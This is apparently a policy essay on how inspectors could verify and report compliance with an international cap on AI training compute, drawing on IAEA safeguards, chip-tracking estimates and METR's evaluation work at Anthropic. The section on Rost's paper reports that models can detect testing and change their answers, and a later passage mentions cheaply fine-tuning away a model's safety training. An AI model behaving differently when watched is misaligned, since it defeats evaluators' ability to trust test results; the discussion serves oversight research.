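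Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers can spread one training run over several sites. But the records of these chips are incomplete. Of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and matched only 15% to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

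IAEA inspectors had the same problem with South Africa's past production, but for chips it should shrink over time. If inspectors monitored every factory from the start of the agreement, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once. The missing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete, whereas missing plutonium stays usable for thousands of years.

### How quickly inspectors would have to notice

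The equivalent of the IAEA's conversion time is the time that hidden chips need to reach the cap:

time = cap ÷ (number of chips × operations per second)

For 25,000 chips, this is 10^26 ÷ (25,000 × 5 × 10^14) = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Hidden chips | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 231 days | 2.3 days |
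| 25,000 | 93 days | 22 hours |
| 100,000 | 23 days | 5.6 hours |

These times assume that the chips are already installed and working together. Moving 25,000 chips and supplying them with power would take more time, during which somebody might notice. But the times could also be shorter if the chips used a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic, as Scher and colleagues assume in one of their estimates. That would roughly double the assumed speed, and 25,000 chips would then need only 47 days.

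If governments wanted a month to react before a run reached 10^26 operations, inspectors would have to discover the missing chips within about two months. Under the draft treaty, each state updates its chip register at least every 90 days. If a government removed 25,000 chips just after one update and had a building ready for them, it would be three days from finishing the run when the next update was due. Another party could then demand an explanation, but the government would have five days to give one, by which time it could have finished the run.

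The draft also has faster checks, including 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips and continuous monitoring of registered sites. These checks are necessary because 25,000 hidden chips would exceed the draft's cap of 10^24 in less than a day. No practical inspection schedule would give useful warning once such a run had started, so inspectors would have to catch the chips on the way to the hidden site.

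### Keeping track of chips and weights

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Suppose a register lists 200,000 chips and 25,000 of them are missing. If inspectors ask to see 18 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.875^18, or about 91%. Nobody can remove 2% of every chip, as someone could with canisters of plutonium. But the test requires serial numbers that are hard to forge, and it can only detect missing chips that were on the register. The draft treaty closes one loophole by treating a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

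Continuity of knowledge over what the chips are doing is more fragile. If a camera fails at a plutonium store, inspectors can measure the canisters again and recover what they knew. If monitoring fails at a data centre, they can recount the chips to confirm that all are present, but not to learn what the chips did in the meantime. At a site with 100,000 chips, a gap of 23 days would be long enough for a complete run at the cap. Inspectors could look for traces in power bills or logs from other devices, but they would have no equivalent to remeasuring the canisters.

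Model weights are the worst case because copying them leaves the inventory unchanged, whereas stealing plutonium reduces it. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring the site closely. But after a security lapse, inspectors could never again be sure that no copy had left. A finding about computing would also do very little to show who has a model that one party trained lawfully and another stole.

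### Who would announce the result

Most of this literature is about checking compliance, with little on how to report it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave institutions to later research. Baker and colleagues focus on methods rather than on which organisation should use them. They suggest graded responses to ambiguous evidence, but not graded findings. Inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause, and finally impose partial penalties.

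Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that would run the checks and pass everything it learned to the United States and China. Those two countries would also be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide whether a party had violated the treaty. The Council would act by consensus, so either country could presumably block a finding that it had violated the treaty, or a special inspection on its own territory. No member of the IAEA's Board has such a veto.

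The draft doesn't provide for a yearly public statement on each country. The head of the technical body could publish details of tests on AI models, but only if this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Unlike the IAEA system, the draft attaches a consequence to uncertainty. If inspectors can't get sufficient assurance about how someone is using a set of chips, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors then verify that they stay off. A government that obstructed inspectors until they could draw no conclusion would therefore lose the use of its chips.

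Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would certify countries' regulation of advanced AI. Countries without a certificate could not import the best chips. Because certification would be yes-or-no, with a heavy penalty for countries that lack it, the agency would have no mild way to report a partial failure.

None of these proposals appears to set out graded public findings like the IAEA's.

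### Four specimen findings

The findings in this table are an illustration, not a published proposal. They adapt the IAEA's wording to a cap of 10^26 operations.

| Finding | Specimen wording | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant computing | "We found no sign of an unreported training run above the cap, or of undeclared chips that could support one. All relevant computing stayed within the agreement." | Everything needed for declared computing, plus suppliers' records that match the register, short-notice access to undeclared places, and a search using satellite images, power records, interviews and intelligence |
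| Declared computing | "We found no sign that anyone used declared chips for an unreported run above the cap. Declared computing stayed within the agreement. We have not reached a conclusion about undeclared chips because [reason]." | A full register, random checks of chips at every site, an unbroken record of custody, and records that explain nearly all the work the chips could have done |
| Named facilities only | "Computing at [names of sites] stayed within the agreement. This finding does not cover any other chips in the country." | The same evidence as for declared computing, but only from the named sites |
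| No conclusion | "We could not establish whether computing in this country stayed within the agreement because [reason]." | None; inspectors state what they lacked and who or what prevented them from getting it |

The reasons in square brackets are the main departure from the IAEA's practice. They would let a reader distinguish a country that refused a search from one where inspectors had not yet finished. The wording of the declared-material conclusion alone does not always make that distinction clear.

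To draw the first finding, the inspectorate would also have to decide how many missing chips it could tolerate. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 6,300 H100s a full year, so a yearly finding could perhaps tolerate somewhat fewer than that missing across the whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to be unreliable below 10,000, even without concealment, so the inspectorate could not rely mainly on searching for buildings. It would need good records from chip factories and importers, which it may not have for older chips. In the first years of an agreement, an honest inspectorate might be unable to draw this finding for any country with a large stock of chips.

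The third finding would matter most for governments that opened their commercial data centres and kept military ones closed. The IAEA accepts a similar arrangement with the five nuclear-weapon states. It would be a much bigger concession in an AI agreement, because the NPT was meant to stop other countries from acquiring what those five already had, whereas an agreement to cap training would have to bind the countries with the most chips. The draft treaty allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites but does not exempt those sites.

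### A country with 25,000 missing chips

Suppose suppliers' records show that a country imported 200,000 chips. Its government registered 175,000 of them at 12 data centres. Inspectors confirmed that those chips were present, and records accounted for nearly all the work they could have done. The government says it scrapped the other 25,000 after they broke down, but it has no proof.

The country would receive the second finding, that declared computing stayed within the agreement, but not the first, because the missing chips could complete a run at the cap in about 93 days. Inspectors would have no evidence of a violation. The government may be telling the truth, or a dealer may have smuggled the chips abroad, where they would be another country's hidden stock.

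Suppose the government had instead registered all 200,000 chips and then lost 25,000. Inspectors could no longer vouch for everything it had declared, so it would receive only the third finding, which would cover the 12 data centres by name. The same number of chips would be missing in both cases, but, oddly, the more open government would get the narrower result. Nuclear safeguards have the same weakness, since Syria's undeclared uranium did not affect the conclusion about its declared material.

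An AI inspectorate could correct this by treating a chip as declared once either the importing government or a supplier reports it. The country would then receive the third finding in both versions of the story. The IAEA does something similar when it matches every reported export of nuclear material against a receipt. The inspectorate should also print the number of missing chips beside the finding. Otherwise, "declared computing stayed within the agreement" could reassure readers even when the country might be most of the way through a forbidden training run.

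A yearly statement would still come too late to stop that run, because 25,000 chips could reach the cap almost four times in the 12 months it covered. The inspectorate would have to tell governments within weeks of noticing that the chips were missing, as the IAEA's Director General can do in serious cases. It would then use the yearly finding to record whether anyone had explained where the chips went.

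## Arguments for and against graded findings in AI agreements

The case for reporting compliance with an AI agreement in grades, as the IAEA does for nuclear material, rests on five premises:

1. Inspectors will be able to verify only part of what the agreement covers.
2. If so, a yes-or-no verdict would overstate what they know or suppress some of it.
3. Governments will grant more access in order to get a better grade.
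4. Readers will understand the grades.
5. Whatever inspectors grade will stay stable long enough for them to report on it.

There is good evidence that verification will be partial and that a simple verdict would hide this. It is harder to predict how governments and readers would respond to grades. AI also changes so fast that some rules could stop serving their purpose within a few years.

### How partial verification would be

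Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verification, but they presume that no check will work perfectly. Inspectors might conclude, for example, that a state is 90% likely to be complying. That is reassuring about one state, but if ten states each had an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all ten complied would be 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Smugglers already move advanced chips in quantities that would matter to an AI agreement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which a network used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, close to the 6,300 that could reach the example cap in a year.

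Checks on declared chips also leave a margin of error. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all the work their chips do and that outside auditors check the totals. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million H100 chips, 6% of a year's computing is about 9.5 × 10^26 operations, enough for nine runs at the cap.

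### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has twice reached conclusions that a yes or no could not express. Both were about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the company's evidence for it inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. A yes-or-no answer would have left out either the poor evidence or METR's view of the risk.

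The second case is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A verdict is least informative when the evidence is close to the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

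Grades also have boundaries, so a state that just misses the top grade could make the same complaint. But getting the next grade down harms a state less than failing a pass/fail judgment, especially if inspectors publish the number they used to decide the grade.

The advantage of yes-or-no answers is secrecy. Baker and colleagues point out that an automated compliance test reveals the least about a company's code and data if it returns only a yes or a no. The case against yes-or-no verdicts applies only to the overall finding, so inspectors could run such tests at every data centre and then grade the country by how much of its computing the tests had covered.

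### Would governments open up for a better grade?

Governments could reward countries that receive broader findings by allowing them larger imports of advanced chips. Belfield treats access to these chips as the main incentive for joining an agreement, but his proposal makes that access all-or-nothing.

Offering chips as a reward would work best on the countries that matter least to the agreement. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited by Gomes, about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance is in the United States and about 15% is in China. Chips would be a weak reward for the United States, whose companies design most of them.

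Greater access can also expose problems. METR saw far more than the public did, and its account was less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own. A government that expected the same might prefer a modest grade based on a few well-kept sites. The inspectorate could reduce this temptation by reporting access and results separately, instead of combining them as the IAEA's conclusions do. An open country with one unanswered question would then receive full credit for its openness.

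The nuclear record offers modest support for the premise. States replaced their outdated protocols somewhat faster around the time the IAEA stopped drawing conclusions for those states, though most of them had little to hide. Grades may prompt slow governments to act sooner, but they are unlikely to persuade a government that is cheating to comply.

### What readers make of a careful finding

Press coverage of METR's work suggests that qualifications get lost. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives this range in its text but not in its headline.

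Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. The French news site Clubic promised in a headline announcing METR's arrival at Anthropic that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators (Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Three weeks later, METR published a report from which Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

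Neither headline is false, and headline writers would probably drop the word "declared" from "declared computing" in the same way. The best defence of grades here is that people who misread a grade usually mistake it for a verdict. A reader who takes "declared computing stayed within the agreement" to mean "the country complied" is no worse off than if inspectors had announced that the country complied, and more careful readers are better off.

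### Capabilities cannot be counted like uranium

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that the IAEA's methods would not transfer to an agreement that limits what AI models can do, such as a ban on models that can carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. The paper rates six ways of overseeing AI, including an IAEA-style system, on six criteria from political theory, such as legitimacy and accountability. The IAEA scores well on accountability because its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Testers cannot prove that an AI model lacks a banned capability, although they can show that it has one.

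Rost adds two further difficulties that nuclear inspectors do not face. Testers may have to understand a model that outperforms them. Models can also detect when someone is testing them, with an accuracy of about 80% in research that Rost cites, and change their answers, whereas a reactor runs the same way whether or not inspectors are present.

A defender of the nuclear comparison could correctly reply that the IAEA cannot prove a negative either, since it never shows that a country has no secret plant. But the agency can list the physical steps a state would need to take to obtain bomb material and look for each one. Nobody has a comparable list of ways to get a dangerous capability out of a model. Such a capability might appear only with a clever prompt, a new tool or a little extra training.

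Negotiators could instead choose a number that tends to change with capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but listed several drawbacks, including that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

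The choice of measure can make a large difference to a graded finding. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. An inspectorate that graded countries by their models' loss would have treated the two as equals. A loss limit would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

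Direct tests are becoming less useful as models improve, because when a model passes nearly every test, its score doesn't show how much further its abilities go. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* makes a similar point about companies that justify releasing a model by showing that its abilities stay below some limit.

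Rost's objection therefore seems decisive against grading countries on what their models can do. It has much less force against grading countries' use of chips, which inspectors can count. Negotiators could also require companies to run certain tests and report the scores. Inspectors could then verify that a company had run the tests properly, without vouching for the model's safety.

### A cap that loses its meaning

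The IAEA can keep its significant quantity unchanged for decades, but better training methods steadily reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of about six each year. The country with 25,000 hidden chips would now need 93 days for a training run of 10^26 operations. If that trend continued, it could produce an equally capable model in about 15 days next year.

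| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Time for 25,000 hidden chips | Chips needed to finish in 93 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 93 days | 25,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 days | 4,200 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 days | 690 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 10 hours | 120 |

After about two and a half years, 10^24 operations would achieve what 10^26 achieve now. After three years, inspectors would have to look for groups of about 120 H100s, equivalent to about 350 high-end consumer gaming cards by Baker and colleagues' conversion.

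The example cap may already be too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took far fewer, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An inspectorate enforcing a cap of 10^26 could have found Anthropic fully compliant on those models.

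On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). One such proposal, Plan A, would publish new training methods, assuming that inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to use them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's strongest public models had used more than 10^26 operations, and that matching one of them with the newest methods would still take about that many. If he is right, the cap still covers the most worrying models, but only narrowly.

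The sixfold estimate could also be out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's published figures for 13 of its models and found that the logarithm of perplexity, a standard way of expressing loss, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Bigger training runs also lower the loss, so this does not show that training methods became seven times more efficient, but it is a reason not to plan on steady progress.

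Negotiators could lower the cap on a fixed schedule. Rost describes a partial model from American medical regulation, in which the Food and Drug Administration approves in advance the changes a manufacturer may make to an AI device and the conditions that trigger a new review. An agreement could likewise specify how the cap would fall and what evidence would make it fall faster, so governments would not have to renegotiate it every year.

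Governments want the cap to affect only a few advanced systems and also to hold the danger constant, but these goals require moving it in opposite directions. Belfield writes that they intend the 10^26 threshold to rise over time to meet the first goal. To meet the second, they would have to lower it, perhaps sixfold a year, and inspect ever smaller projects. Belfield accepts that significant algorithmic improvements would make his proposals "much less motivating".

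As training methods change, a graded finding that a country stayed below the cap in 2026 remains true, but it becomes a poorer guide to danger each year. Inspectors should therefore print the cap and the date it was last revised next to the grade. On the sixfold estimate, an unrevised cap might be useful for one or two annual reports, but hardly for ten.

### Copied weights, slow reports and exempt states

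A computing cap cannot undo the release of a model, and inspectors cannot recall files that people have copied. Gomes notes that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of which people can run on their own computers. In one experiment he cites, researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Work on that scale is far below any computing threshold.

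Large-scale use of a copied model still takes many chips, and the methods that Baker and colleagues describe cover both training and use. Inspectors might therefore notice a government running a stolen model on thousands of chips, but they would not notice a criminal running a smaller one at home. An inspectorate should state that its findings exclude such small-scale use.

Yearly reports would be too slow for almost any computing rule. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish a breakdown of their computing use every two weeks, with an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Baker and colleagues estimate that making most checks several times faster would multiply their cost by roughly the same factor, and that extra speed stops helping once diplomats take days to respond. Checking for missing chips every two weeks would give inspectors at least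 six chances to notice the 25,000 missing chips during a 93-day run. On the sixfold estimate, the run would be short enough next year to give them about one chance, and the year after that it could easily fall between two checks.

Faster reporting is therefore worth having, but it only buys time.

The hardest objection to answer is that the leading AI states might accept only limited checks, as nuclear-weapon states do. Rost points out that other countries have long contested this inequality in the nuclear system. The same inequality would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement. According to figures Gomes cites, full inspections that exempted the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the world's AI computing cluster performance.

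A finding for "named facilities only" would make its limit clear, and inspectors could add what share of the country's known chips those facilities held. "Computing at three sites stayed within the agreement; these sites hold 8% of the country's known chips" would mislead few people. But such an agreement would still not be worth much, however accurately its findings were labelled. The objection is to the terms that powerful states might demand, which no reporting system can fix.

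### "No conclusion" as a refuge

A government that is breaking the rules might be satisfied with "no conclusion". It could keep inspectors out, receive the same result as a country at war, and avoid a finding that it had cheated.

Whether a government gains by refusing to let inspectors in depends on the penalties. Suppose a country would lose four years of chip imports if inspectors proved a violation, and they would have a 50% chance of proving it if the government let them in. The government would then lose two years of imports on average by letting them in. If it cared only about that average, it would refuse whenever it would lose less by refusing. In general, if P is the penalty for a proven violation and d is the chance of proving it, the loss from refusing has to be greater than d × P to deter such a government.

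But an honest country whose data centres had been attacked would also receive "no conclusion", and should not be penalised for it. The inspectorate could avoid this by reporting a government's refusal of access separately from the finding that it could draw no conclusion about the country's computing. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define failure to cooperate as a violation in itself, or presume that it indicates a more serious one.

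A cleverer government would cooperate just enough to keep every incident ambiguous. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties that apply with some probability, so that a state cannot safely commit one large violation through many ambiguous ones. This would deter some cheating but would sometimes punish honest mistakes. The draft treaty requires operators to switch off chips they cannot account for. This rule may be fairer because it removes the danger without requiring anyone to decide who is at fault.

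### What happened when evaluators moved into Anthropic

Some of these arguments have had a small practical test. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six people received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

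METR had been working there since August. Bot Mutiny reports that in eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on the computing used for training, headcount and AI use. This suggests that a small team can learn a good deal about an AI company within months if the company cooperates.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. The arrangement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

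An AI inspectorate should copy that rule, which gives readers more information than the IAEA's published Statement does. But Anthropic includes computing and training information in what it considers commercially sensitive, and inspectors would need that information to enforce a training cap. Governments would probably insist on even more secrecy for military data centres. The inspectorate might then have to publish grades with little supporting evidence that outsiders could check.

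The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that the two organisations are socially too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

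METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic's evidence, which counts against the charge that it is too close to the company to be useful. But METR can only publish criticism and has no power to stop Anthropic from doing anything. Gyges is right that a bank regulator is in a much stronger position.

This evidence comes from a company that invited its evaluators in under a contract. A state that had signed a treaty would owe inspectors access even if it objected, though it might be able to leave the treaty, as North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT in 2003. It could also use secrecy laws, police and soldiers to keep inspectors out. METR's experience is therefore good evidence of what willing hosts will permit, but weak evidence of what inspectors could find in a country trying to deceive them.

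### A verdict, a probability or a grade

The table shows how the main alternatives differ when applied to the country that imported 200,000 chips and cannot account for 25,000 of them. Its wording is illustrative.

| Form of report | What governments would read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | "Compliant" or "not compliant" | The result depends on who has to prove the case |
| Probability | "Between 70% and 95% likely to have complied" | Inspectors have no sound basis for the figures |
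| Grade, with a separate decision on breach | "Computing at 12 named sites stayed within the agreement; 25,000 imported chips are missing" | Governments may decide slowly or for political reasons |

Suppose a country says it scrapped some chips but can't prove it, and inspectors find no violation. Under a pass-or-fail verdict, the country passes if inspectors have to prove a violation. If the country has to prove compliance, it fails, even if it did scrap the chips. Negotiators would have to choose one of these rules in advance, and neither result would show that the evidence was inconclusive. A pass-or-fail verdict would be simple to enforce, which is why it suits Belfield's certificates for importing chips. But countries would press inspectors harder for a pass when they had more to lose by failing.

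A probability would convey doubt more directly than a grade, and governments could combine the figures for several countries, as in the example of ten states with a 90% chance each. But inspectors would have no sound starting estimate of the probability, just as they have none for secret nuclear programmes. METR could give a range for Anthropic's rate of progress because it had past results to measure, but nobody has a record of how often governments hide chips and claim to have scrapped them. Inspectors should give error margins only for what they can measure, such as the share of a data centre's work that its records explain.

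A grade would give governments the relevant facts and leave them to decide whether the missing chips amount to a breach, as the IAEA's Board does with the Secretariat's findings. They might decide badly, or not at all if a powerful state could block the vote. Even then, the number of missing chips would be on record for other governments to act on. This seems the best of the three for a computing cap, provided that inspectors publish the grade before the vote.

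### Which rules suit grades

Grades are useful when inspectors can check part of what a rule covers and say clearly which part. Inspectors can do this for some AI rules but not others.

| Rule | How inspectors should report |
|---|---|
| Developers must run agreed tests and report the scores | Yes or no for each declared model |
| No training run may exceed a computing cap | Grades, with the current cap and the number of missing chips |
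| No country may own more than a set number of chips | Grades, although only the broadest one means much |
| Companies may use only a set share of their computing to improve AI | A percentage with an error margin |
| No model may have a particular dangerous capability | Test results, without a grade for compliance |
| Nobody may possess a banned model | No general finding; only confirmed cases |

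A limit on chip ownership is an unusual case because how the chips are used is irrelevant. Baker and colleagues note that to verify such a limit, inspectors need only collect declarations and check that nobody has large undeclared clusters. A finding about declared chips alone would therefore show little more than that the government's declared total was within the limit.

A limit on the share of computing that goes into improving AI is harder to grade, because somebody has to decide what counts as improving AI. Anthropic already plans to have outside evaluators monitor how it divides its computing, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a definition that they hope reasonable experts would largely agree on. They accept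 that its boundaries are fuzzy, and would rather count some harmless work towards the limit than let a company disguise research on more powerful models as something else.

Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it left out of the total. Auditors would choose the projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. Outsiders could then judge whether the company had classified its work honestly. If experts disagreed about many of the 30, the published percentage would be too unreliable to support a grade.
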